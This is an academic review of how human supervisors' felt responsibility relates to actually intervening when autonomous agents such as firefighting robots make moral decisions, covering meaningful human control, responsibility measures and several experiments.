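# Felt responsibility and actual intervention when people delegate moral decisions to autonomous agents

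## A person supervising an agent that makes moral decisions

An autonomous agent is an AI system or robot that can make decisions and carry them out itself. When its decisions can hurt people, the organisation that uses it usually appoints a person to supervise it. The supervisor monitors the agent and may change or stop what it is about to do. Firefighting is one example. The fire brigade of Rotterdam already sends robots into buildings too dangerous for its crews, and *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) describes a simulation based on that work. In the simulation, a robot searches a burning office building and finds a critically injured victim. The victim may die without help, but the heat or a collapse may kill firefighters who go in, so someone has to decide whether to send them. The robot proposes whether it or its supervisor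 should make the decision, and the supervisor can overrule the proposal.

A supervisor who feels responsible for what happens to the victim and the crew may still not step in. Participants in the simulation took over only about 27% of the decisions that, by the study's own standard, a human should have made.

### Moral sensitivity and allocation

Whether to risk a crew for a victim is a morally sensitive decision. Which corridor to search first mostly is not. An earlier paper by the same team, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, defines a morally sensitive situation as one in which what somebody does can affect the welfare, rights or values of someone else, directly or indirectly. Sensitivity comes in degrees, so a robot can estimate it. For the simulation, Verhagen and colleagues asked firefighters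 which features of a fire matter most, had 54 people rate how morally sensitive various situations were, and fitted a linear regression for each kind of decision. For the rescue decision the formula is

M = 6.47 − 0.050·R − 1.91·T − 0.48·D

where M is the predicted moral sensitivity on a scale from zero to six, R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise. With 60 minutes left, a temperature above the threshold and a victim far from the source, M is 3.47. With 20 minutes left it is 5.47. (The last term is a little odd, since it makes a victim near the fire less of a moral problem than one far away.) The number estimates how a group of raters would score the situation, and they could be wrong about it.

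Psychologists use "moral sensitivity" differently, to mean a person's awareness of how their actions affect others and of what else they could do. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reviews this tradition, which James Rest began. It opens with the example of a recall coordinator at Ford who looked at photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, then voted against a recall. He later wrote that his concern for people's lives, which used to wake him at night, had faded in the job. In the sense used here, the decision about the Pinto was highly sensitive regardless of what the coordinator noticed. A supervisor can likewise overlook a decision that scores near the top of the scale.

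In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) count any decision that affects human values as moral, including a decision to refrain from acting or to delegate to someone else. By that definition, a supervisor who knowingly lets the robot decide about the victim has also made a moral decision.

Allocation is the assignment of a decision to the human or to the agent, and reallocation is a change to that assignment. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) treats both as tasks separate from making the decision. A supervisor who takes the rescue decision from the robot performs a self-reallocation, and one who hands a decision to the robot performs an agent-reallocation. Either change leaves open whether the crew goes in. A supervisor may expect the robot to choose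 correctly and still take over because they believe a person ought to make such a choice.

### In, on and off the loop

Engineers describe the human as being in, on or off the loop. *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on adjustable autonomy, tentatively traces the word "loop" to control theory, where a system keeps measuring and correcting itself until it reaches a desired state. A human in the loop approves each of the agent's actions. Most firefighting robots still work this way, because firefighters steer them remotely. A human on the loop monitors the agent and steps in when necessary, for instance to overrule the robot's route or take over a moral decision. When the human is off the loop, the robot explores the building and makes moral decisions without an operator.

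*Human control of AI systems* sets out how these terms are used in the debate on autonomous weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can select and attack targets itself, but an operator can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop needs no human. Elsewhere, the terms are used loosely. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, reports that the most common distinction is between human participation that the system needs in order to function and human monitoring that is optional.

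If the human does nothing, an agent that needs approval waits, while an agent with a human on the loop carries on. To change the outcome, the on-the-loop supervisor has to notice a problem and then act. This is harder than it sounds, but people accept it because steering a robot by hand takes up an operator's whole attention and is often unworkable. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that in military settings the radio link may fail, events may move too fast for remote steering, or there may be more robots than available pilots.

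### Three designs for a team

A person and an agent can divide the work in several ways between full approval and full autonomy. Van der Waa and colleagues described three and built each into a simulation of a hospital during a pandemic. Patients keep arriving, there are not enough beds, and the team sends each patient to intensive care, to a general ward or home.

In the design called data-driven decision support, an agent trained on people's earlier decisions only advises the doctor. It recommends a form of care, gives its confidence and, if the doctor prefers another option, explains why it did not recommend that one. The doctor still makes every decision, so keeps the whole workload and has to read the advice as well. A less visible job is noticing when poor advice has biased one's own judgement.

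Under dynamic task allocation, the agent makes the ordinary decisions and gives the morally sensitive ones to the human, who can change the allocation at any time. For example, if two patients need the last intensive care bed, the agent refers both to the doctor and continues placing the others. The agent must recognise when a decision involves moral values but need not know how to resolve it, so van der Waa and colleagues think a simpler model of human values is enough. The human has to make the decisions the agent hands over and also check the ones it keeps. A doctor who can change the allocation may feel in control without having enough time to review it properly.

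Supervised autonomy delegates the most to the agent, which makes all the decisions, including moral ones, using values it took from the human beforehand. In the simulation, a questionnaire asked whether patients should get priority by age, profession, gender or family situation. The agent then gave each patient 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average and 1 for mild, and added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each stated priority. Patients who scored 2.5 or more went to intensive care, those who scored from 1.5 up to 2.5 went to the ward, and the rest were sent home. If a doctor stated a priority on all four questions, a patient with average symptoms could score anywhere from 1.0 to 3.0, so demographics alone could determine whether that patient went to intensive care or home. The doctor watches the agent work and may ask for explanations, but makes corrections afterwards, when the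 two go through the values again. The doctor therefore influences decisions mostly through the initial instructions, and a careless answer to the questionnaire can affect decisions from the first patient onward.

The agent for dynamic task allocation used the same scores as the autonomous agent but handled ties differently. When two patients with equal scores needed the last bed, it left the choice to the doctor, while the autonomous agent gave the bed to whichever patient came first.

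Whether the supervisor steps in matters most under dynamic task allocation, the design the firefighting robot uses. An agent that only advises cannot act without the human, and the supervisor of a fully autonomous agent mostly waits for the next round of instructions. Under dynamic task allocation, the robot hands over the decisions it classifies as sensitive, so the supervisor is not asked about sensitive decisions that it fails to flag. Verhagen and colleagues list among the design's disadvantages that an operator with too much or too little to do may miss moral decisions the robot has kept.

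### Meaningful human control

People usually justify having a supervisor by the principle of meaningful human control, which holds that humans should remain in control of what autonomous systems do, and therefore morally responsible for it. The principle comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. It includes the word "meaningful" because a person can be present and control very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes this point about systems that run at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities, where putting a person in charge of oversight does not guarantee that the person will be effective.

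*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the principle its best-known philosophical form. The paper started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of how people control their own actions, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The process fails to respond to reasons when someone with agoraphobia sees a stranger in need, knows that helping is right, but cannot leave the house. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the process behind their actions is not their own. The paper then treated the machine as part of the process by which people act, and arrived at two conditions.

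The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes. A system can give good results and still track the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and would have called a husky in snow a wolf. The rescue formula is a milder case because it has no term for the crew's exhaustion. If firefighters consider exhaustion a reason to hold back, the robot's estimate does not track that reason.

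Tracing requires at least one person who designs or works with the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' concern, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Together they have all the necessary knowledge, but nobody is in a position to control the weapon.

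Meaningful control does not make the outcome good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon and is culpable for that reason.

Experts disagree about whether control requires a human at the moment of decision. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject that as a general requirement. Van der Waa and colleagues allow agents to take every action during an operation, provided that the team's behaviour fits human values and guidelines and that people experience control, for example because they gave the instructions. Van Diggelen and colleagues want humans to make all moral decisions, which sounds stricter, but they let a machine carry out decisions that humans made earlier, as a guided torpedo does. It is less clear whether a naval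 mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain ship also does this, and they concede that the boundary is a matter of expert judgement. People who decide in advance have time to think but know less about the situation, while a supervisor on the loop sees the situation itself but may have hardly any time.

Verhagen and colleagues also report an argument that the tracking condition blurs the difference between the reasons that do move people and the reasons that should, and that tracing alone should therefore determine who is responsible. If that is right, responsibility depends even more on the supervisor's understanding.

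### Responsibility and the need to act

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an action only if the person had enough control over it and knew enough about it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* divides the control condition into a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it, and the freedom to choose. For the knowledge condition, the same encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what they are doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives. In the fire case, the supervisor would have to know that the robot decides if they leave the allocation alone, that lives depend on the decision, roughly what could follow from each option, and that they can take over. Philosophers disagree about the details,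 and some deny that awareness of alternatives is necessary.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person from blame. In the encyclopedia's example, a man presses a button that he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing. If he ignored a clear warning sign above the button, he may be to blame for his ignorance. A supervisor who skipped the robot's training course is in much the same position. The case is harder when a supervisor knows in general that the robot misjudges some situations but is not thinking about it when the victim appears. Some philosophers hold that blame requires a conscious belief at the time of action, which would excuse this supervisor. Others reply that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food is still to blame, and that tacit knowledge is often sufficient for blame.

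The control condition limits what an organisation can fairly ask of a supervisor. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a self-driving car that suddenly hands a difficult situation on the motorway to its driver. The driver never has control, because there is no time to understand what is happening, and becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design.

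Even when a supervisor has the time, information and authority to intervene, naming that person in advance settles only who will answer for a death. It helps the victim in the burning office, or a crew that the robot is about to send in, only if the supervisor acts while the decision is still open. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to require people who are "capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent the harm, as well as to help find someone to blame after an accident. Verhagen and colleagues likewise want humans to be aware of their moral responsibility and equipped to act on it.

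Designers can give supervisors much of the capability to intervene through clear displays, explanations and a working override button. Motivation is harder to build in, so designers rely on the supervisor's own sense of responsibility, expecting that people who feel responsible for the outcome will watch more closely and take over when they should. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore recommend that team designs help the human develop a sense of responsibility for the agent's behaviour, but this benefits the victim only if people who feel responsible also intervene.

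## What felt responsibility is and how it is measured

Researchers have to measure felt responsibility to find out whether people who feel it also intervene. This is difficult because "responsible" has several meanings, and a supervisor who agrees with "I feel responsible" on a questionnaire could have any of them in mind.

### Senses of responsibility

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if their actions helped bring it about. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. A person is answerable for something that has happened if others may call them to account for it, and perhaps blame them. Forward-looking responsibility is the obligation to make things go well from now on. In a chapter on civilian harm in war, Devitt (2022) uses a similar list that also includes legal liability and the trustworthiness of a person or organisation.

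A supervisor can have any of these without the others. Suppose the firefighting robot sends a crew into a building and the roof falls on them. If the supervisor was on shift but the radio link had failed, she had a duty to oversee the decision but no causal part in it. If she was off shift and her bag caught the console and cancelled an order to retreat, she helped cause the injuries, although she had no duty there and few people would blame her. A brigade might also require its senior supervisor to account for every injury, even on shifts she did not work, so she would have to answer for injuries she neither caused nor had a duty to prevent. Finally, if she walks into the control room off shift while the crew is still outside and sees on the screen that the roof is sagging, she ought to speak up, even though she has no duty under the rota and there is no injury yet for her to have caused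 or to answer for.

Intervention depends mostly on that last kind of responsibility. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, similarly distinguishes accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision, from responsibility, which is closer to a duty to get a task done. Accountability often comes from the law or an employer, while people can take on responsibility themselves. A supervisor may know that she will have to sign the accident report and still not think it is her job to check the robot's next decision.

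### Felt, attributed and causal responsibility

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person judges themselves to be for an outcome, while attributed responsibility is how responsible other people judge that person to be. Either can differ from the person's actual share in causing the outcome.

Surveys usually measure attributed responsibility with a made-up accident. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated a driver, the car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100 on the question "To what extent is each actor responsible for the accident?" They separately rated whether the driver would have been aware of the situation and could have taken control successfully. The separate ratings were sensible because participants blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Attributed responsibility also depends on the formal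 arrangement. According to *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people hold the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible than the supervisor of a completely autonomous one.

These ratings help predict whom the public will blame, but they are poor evidence of what the supervisor felt, because the raters were never in the supervisor's position.

### Rating scales

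Researchers usually measure felt responsibility by asking people how much they agree with a statement. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) showed 274 participants ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into difficulty. In each video, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six actions and others with four, two or one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a bad outcome to judge. They then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

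Participants who had only one available action felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six, and felt responsibility did not detectably differ among those three groups. The scale therefore reflects whether a person had a choice.

It is less clear what else the rating measures. Participants who felt responsible for the drone crash in the last video were responding to a choice that could not have prevented it, though they did not know this. Participants also judged the same crash whether they had watched carefully throughout or clicked idly. A careful participant may feel worse about the crash and give a higher rating, or may reason that they did what they could and give a lower one.

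A rating taken after a bad outcome may therefore measure guilt rather than readiness to act. Researchers can ask about the two separately. Faas and colleagues also asked about causing the crash, being able to prevent it, control, blame and deserved punishment. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), who had people share a decision about money with a human or a machine, report perceived responsibility and guilt as separate results. Extra items do not solve the problem of timing, however, because participants already know how things turned out when they answer. "I was responsible" is also the more respectable answer for someone whose job was oversight.

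### Sense of agency and intentional binding

The sense of agency is the feeling of making something happen. It involves much less than responsibility, since people have it even when they switch on a lamp. Researchers can ask people about it directly, but *Intentional Binding Merely A Procedural Confound* notes that the answers may be biased, which is why many psychologists prefer an indirect measure.

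The most popular indirect measure is intentional binding. A participant presses a key, a tone follows shortly afterwards, and the participant judges when the events happened or how long the gap was. People tend to perceive the gap as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily. Patrick Haggard and colleagues first reported the effect about a decade before *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* (Moore and Obhi, 2012) reviewed the research. Researchers treat a greater shortening of the perceived gap as a sign of a stronger sense of having caused the tone, so participants do not have to report that feeling themselves.

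Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, measured agency implicitly and responsibility explicitly. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of harming others. Implicit agency was higher in morally challenging trials than in other trials, while explicit responsibility fell when the cadets interacted with either of two AIs. These results do not necessarily conflict, because they come from different comparisons. However, a researcher who reported only one of the measures would give a different account of the experiment from a researcher who reported only the other.

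Binding may not measure agency. In the virtual-reality experiment of *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, the effect was equally large whether or not participants acted intentionally, as long as the timing and location of what they perceived matched. Perhaps people perceive a cause and its effect as close together in time, whoever produced the cause. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) argues that earlier experiments failed to separate intention from other possible causes of binding.

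The effect is not a sound basis for judging individuals, even for researchers who accept that it exists. The conference paper *Intentional binding* examined participants individually and found that 15 of 35 in a pilot study, and 11 of 20 in a public dataset, had an average shift opposite to the expected direction for either the action or the outcome, even though the group averages shifted in the expected direction.

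Researchers also cannot use binding to study cases where a supervisor fails to intervene. The method times the gap from an act, and a supervisor who lets the robot carry on has not pressed anything.

### Interviews

Devitt proposes interviewing military operators who work with AI using an extension of the critical decision method, in which a researcher takes someone back through an incident and asks about each decision in turn. Devitt adds questions such as "At what decision points did you feel responsible?", along with exactly when the feeling stopped and what affected it. Similar questions cover whether operators felt free to apply their own considerations and capable of deciding, which correspond roughly to the control condition for moral responsibility. Devitt intends existing tests of situational awareness to cover the knowledge condition.

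An operator might report feeling responsible for choosing the search area but not for how the robot classified what it found there. A single rating at the end of a mission would hide this difference, which designers need to know about. Devitt also treats an overdeveloped sense of responsibility as a harm to the operator, associated with moral injury (the lasting distress of having acted against one's own moral beliefs), so a higher score on a responsibility scale is not always better.

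Devitt proposes the questions but gives no results from using them. They take a lot of time, and the answers depend on memory and are hard to compare between people. An operator facing an inquiry also has a reason to remember feeling responsible only for decisions that went well.

### Calculating a person's causal share

Felt responsibility can be compared with actual causal responsibility only if there is a number for the latter. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, derive one from information theory. Their measure is the part of a person's choices that one could not have predicted from the system's output. When the system sorts cases into two classes and the human has the final word, it is

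R = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

where X is the human's choice, Y is the system's classification and R is the human's share, from 0 to 1. H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ p·log₂p over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the choice and the classification together, and H(X|Y) is what remains uncertain about the human's choice once the classification is known. (Two later papers by Douer and Meyer print H(X) where H(Y) should stand in the numerator. The version above is the correct one.)

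Suppose a robot recommends a rescue for half of the victims and no rescue for the other half, and the supervisor follows 90% of each kind of recommendation. She therefore also chooses a rescue half the time, so H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. The four combinations of recommendation and choice have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives H(X,Y) = 1.47 bits. Her share is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or 47%, although she went against the recommendations only 10% of the time.

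Her share would be 0% if she always followed the robot and 100% if she ignored it and tossed a coin. It would also be 0% if she always did the opposite of what the robot recommended, because one could still predict every choice from its output. The share therefore doesn't measure how often she overrides the robot or how good her judgement is.

The model also predicts the share a perfectly rational person would have. This share falls as the system gets better at telling the two classes apart and rises as the human gets better at it. In Douer and Meyer's main example, which involves an autonomous weapon, the human's share drops below 20% once the system's ability is more than double the human's. They conclude that a person may make the final decision and still contribute little to the outcome.

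The measure gives a human in the loop and a human on the loop the same share of responsibility if they make the same choices, because the model ignores time and treats passively letting a weapon fire as equivalent to authorising it. This matters here because the two may be very different psychologically. The measure also averages over many decisions and assumes that behaviour is stable, though learning and tiredness can change it.

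For a single event there is no distribution from which to calculate entropy. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore add two measures for investigating a past decision. One compares the probabilities a rational person would have assigned using all the information with those based on the system's information alone and on the person's own information alone. If the system's information alone would have led to the same probabilities, the person's share in the analysis is 0. The other rates how reasonable the chosen action was:

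reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

Here U is the expected value of an action given what the person knew. The best action scores 1 and an action worth one unit less scores 0.37, so the scores depend on the chosen units. The measure is still useful because it also applies to inaction. A supervisor who ignores an alarm from a system with a long record of false alarms may score close to 1 even if that alarm was true.

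### How well people judge their own share

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the share of responsibility a rational person would take, the share participants took and the share they believed they had. Students acting as factory quality inspectors judged whether a rectangle came from a population of longer rectangles, which stood for defective items, or from one of shorter rectangles. The two populations overlapped in length, so nobody could be right every time. An automated aid also classified each item and showed the result as a red or green light. Participants gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for passing a defective one.

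In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with two aids, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly. Douer and Meyer varied the overlap between the rectangles so that, on their own, half of the students could classify items about as well as the weaker aid and the other half about as well as the better one. Each student made 100 decisions with each aid, the first 50 mainly for practice, and then answered three questions about how much they had relied on it.

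The second experiment gave 30 students of low ability two aids that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One was set to balance the two kinds of error according to the students' payoffs. The other was set to avoid missing defects, so much so that it also flagged 65% of the good items.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) later repeated two of the conditions with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair did the task while the other watched. The table gives the results for the students who did the task.

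| Experiment | Student's ability | Aid | Rational share | Actual share | Self-rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, first | low | poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 2019, first | low | good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2019, first | high | poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2019, first | high | good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2019, second | low | good, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2019, second | low | good, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |
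| 2022 | low | poor | 69% | 81% | 4.5 |
| 2022 | low | good | 12% | 49% | 2.5 |

Students took much more than the rational share only when their own ability was low and the aid was good and shared their priorities. In the first experiment, these students scored lower than they would have by copying the aid's light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to people overrating their own ability. When the aid had different priorities, students relied on it far less, as a rational person would. This result is the most relevant to moral decisions, because a supervisor may disagree with a robot about how much risk a crew should take even if the robot assesses the fire better than she does.

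The experiments cannot show that people generally over- or underestimate the share they actually contributed. Across the six conditions of 2019, average self-ratings rose and fell with average actual shares (a correlation of 0.94), and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. But the correlation shows only that people could tell when they contributed more. If the seven-point scale ran evenly from 0 to 100%, a rating of 2.5 would mean 25%, about half of what those students contributed. Nothing justifies reading the scale that way, though, and an actual share of 85% went with a rating of 4.9 in one condition and 4.2 in another.

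In both 2019 experiments, students' responsibility ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had actually contributed. A supervisor who thinks highly of a robot may therefore feel that she has little part in its decisions, whatever she does.

In the 2022 study, the observers' responsibility ratings differed less between the two aids than those of the students who did the task. With the good aid, observers rated the human's responsibility at 3.1, while the students rated their own at 2.5. With the poor aid, the ratings were 4.2 and 4.5. Douer and Meyer also report that managers at a factory held control-room operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the operators' actual contribution justified. Outsiders thus seem to overrate the human's share when the system does most of the task.

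The three questions behind the self-ratings were about reliance and contribution, and none of them used the word "responsible". Another question used the word. It was about whether a human who uses the aid remains responsible for the classification. In the first experiment, students of low ability with the good aid rated this 4.3 and their own contribution 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescale the scores and conclude that people judge others much as they judge themselves. The scores could also mean that people hold the human responsible even when they think the machine did most of the work, but the question was about somebody else, so the answers don't establish which reading is right.

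### A measure that could predict intervention

None of these measures was designed to predict whether a supervisor will step in. To predict that, researchers would have to ask how responsible supervisors feel before they choose whether to intervene. If researchers ask only afterwards, supervisors who intervened may report feeling more responsible because they contributed more to the decision by taking it over.

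The question also has to be about the particular decision, because a supervisor can feel responsible for a rescue mission as a whole while regarding the choice about one victim as the robot's. An average rating for the mission will not show which decisions she would take over.

Finally, the question has to be about a duty to act. A supervisor who agrees that "I am responsible for what happens to this victim" could mean that she expects the blame. "It is up to me to check this decision and take it over if the robot should not make it" is closer to describing a duty to act, but she could agree with it and still not intervene because she thinks the robot is right. Researchers would therefore also need to ask what she thinks of the robot's proposal. Because these questions may prompt people to step in, some participants should face the same decisions without being asked any.

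## Whether sharing a decision with an agent lowers felt responsibility

Sharing decisions with an agent could make a supervisor feel either less or more responsible. If a robot sends a crew into a burning building and a firefighter dies, she may feel less responsible because she can tell herself that the robot decided, much as people do with a colleague or manager. But a robot cannot regret anything, lose its job or stand trial. If she sees herself as the only member of the team who can bear responsibility, she may feel more of it than she would with a human colleague.

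A person who shares a decision with an agent might feel less responsible than if she had decided alone, but more responsible than if she had shared it with a colleague. Most experiments make only one of these comparisons, so their results depend greatly on which one the researchers chose.

### An AI partner or a human partner

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared AI partners with human ones in four online studies. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. They then learned that the pair had made a mistake, but not which of them had caused it, and rated the employee's responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee.

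The table gives the average ratings. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Study | Mistake | Person rated | With an AI | With a colleague | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | discrimination | oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | falsified client finances | another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
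| 2 (602 people) | wrong file numbers | another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | loans that clients could not repay | oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | discrimination | oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4 (601 people) | discrimination | another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

Participants assigned more responsibility to the human whenever the partner was an AI, whether that human was themselves or someone else. This is a little surprising, since people tend to protect themselves when something goes wrong. Participants in Study 4 did protect themselves, rating their own responsibility eight to ten points lower than that of another employee in the same position. But an AI partner raised both ratings by about the same amount.

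Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy: people think that an AI works within limits others have set for it, so the human must be the one who could have acted differently. In Study 2, participants also rated each team member's autonomy, and these ratings accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI partner raised the human's responsibility. This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants rated autonomy after responsibility, on similar sliders, and may have kept their answers consistent. Two rival explanations had less support. Participants with an AI partner did not report a significantly greater threat to their self-worth. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, for instance that it was worse at telling right from wrong, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

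If an agent's perceived autonomy affects felt responsibility, the way people describe the agent might too. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) summarises an experiment by Petersen and Almor on cases in which an AI system causes harm. Some participants read that "Dr. AI" had given advice, and others read that a person had used an AI system to give it. The wording changed whom they held responsible, especially if they had little experience with such systems. The participants were judging other people, though, and a supervisor who works with the same robot every day might pay less attention to wording.

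The bank studies have a more serious limitation. A slider with one team member at each end can only divide responsibility between them. A participant who thinks a machine cannot bear any responsibility has to move the slider towards the human, even if she would feel no more responsible working with an AI than with a colleague. The effect was smallest in Study 1, where the labels mentioned only the participant ("I am not responsible" and "I am responsible"). But Study 1 also used one question where the others used three, so the labels may not explain the smaller effect.

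Participants also did not treat the human as the only party who could bear responsibility. When they rated themselves alongside an AI, they left between 41 and 52 points on the AI's side of the slider. Their answers varied more with an AI than with a colleague (the standard deviations in Study 1 were 33 and 24), so people seem to disagree about whether an AI can bear any responsibility. The slider did not let participants assign responsibility to the bank or the developer, whom some might have preferred to blame.

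Participants in these studies only imagined the mistake, and they heard about it too late to prevent it. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies or measure behaviour. Their results are good evidence that people find it harder to pass responsibility to an AI than to a colleague, but no participants worked alone, so the studies cannot show whether having an AI partner lowers felt responsibility.

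### Advice from a machine

An earlier experiment comes closer to that comparison. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 31 officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators with three levels of help. The cadets saw a radar grid showing groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two thirds of the trials, an enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy, but in the morally difficult trials it also put 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies at risk, with a 10% to 50% probability of death.

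With ten allies at a 30% risk, for example, an attack kills three allies on average, which is better than losing five by holding fire. With twenty allies at a 40% risk, it kills eight on average, so holding fire is better. In one block of trials, the cadets saw only a marker showing which allies were in the danger zone. In another, the system also displayed the risk on a coloured scale. In the third, it recommended whichever option, attacking or not attacking, had the lower expected losses.

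After each block the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely). The average was 84 with the marker alone, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The risk scale and the recommendation each lowered the rating significantly compared with the marker alone, but the difference between them was just short of significant.

The cadets felt less responsible even though the system never made a decision for them. They pressed the key in every trial and then confirmed their choice. A rating of 59 is about four fifths of the way up the scale, so they still felt largely responsible. They had also seen all three versions and may have guessed that the researchers expected them to feel less responsible when they had more help.

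The implicit measure, by contrast, showed no detectable effect of the level of help. Salatino and colleagues measured intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived gap between an action and its consequence. They found less binding in the morally difficult trials than in the easy ones, which is usually read as a weaker sense of agency. In the team's later experiment with cadets, however, agency was higher in the morally challenging trials. This inconsistency is another reason to put more weight on what cadets reported than on binding.

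The cadets' decisions hardly changed, although the responsibility they reported feeling fell by 25 points. The proportion of attacks did not differ significantly between the blocks. Across all trials, including the easy ones, cadets chose the option with the lower expected losses 94% of the time with the marker, 93% with the risk scale and 96% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the risk scale and the recommendation was significant. The task left little room for decisions to change, because cadets could work out the expected losses with simple arithmetic.

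### Losing the choice

The cadets' ratings of their own responsibility fell even though they could still reject the recommendation they received. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues varied how many options an AI took away, and only participants left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash. The two results may be compatible, because every participant in the drone experiment had an AI in the interface, including those who kept all six actions. The AI may have lowered felt responsibility in all four groups, which the experiment could not detect without a group that had no AI. Each participant also saw only one version, so nobody could compare having six options with having two.

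Participants with one action also gave lower ratings for having caused the crash and for their knowledge of the situation. The lower ratings for causing the crash make sense, but the lower ratings for knowledge are harder to explain, since all groups watched the same videos with the same displays. Perhaps people stop working out what is happening when they have nothing to choose between. Consistent with this, participants with one action answered faster than the other groups.

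Faas and colleagues are inconsistent on whether responsibility moved to the AI. They write in the abstract that judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. But in the results they report that ratings of the AI differed significantly between participants with one action and those with six, while ratings of the developer did not. The safest reading is that people who lose their choice feel less responsible themselves, whether or not they hold anyone else more responsible.

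The interface let participants reject every action, even if they had only one, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues report 44 of 2,800 decisions in their discussion, but their counts for each group (22 with one action, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six) add up to 50. The counts may come from different versions of the data, since the total of 2,800 matches the 280 people they recruited rather than the 274 they kept.

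Rejecting everything was a poor option because it did nothing to help the drone. Faas and colleagues call it a pseudo-choice. It evidently did not make people feel responsible, which is a problem for any system whose supervisor can only refuse. The supervisor of the firefighting robot has a better option, because she can make the decision about the victim herself.

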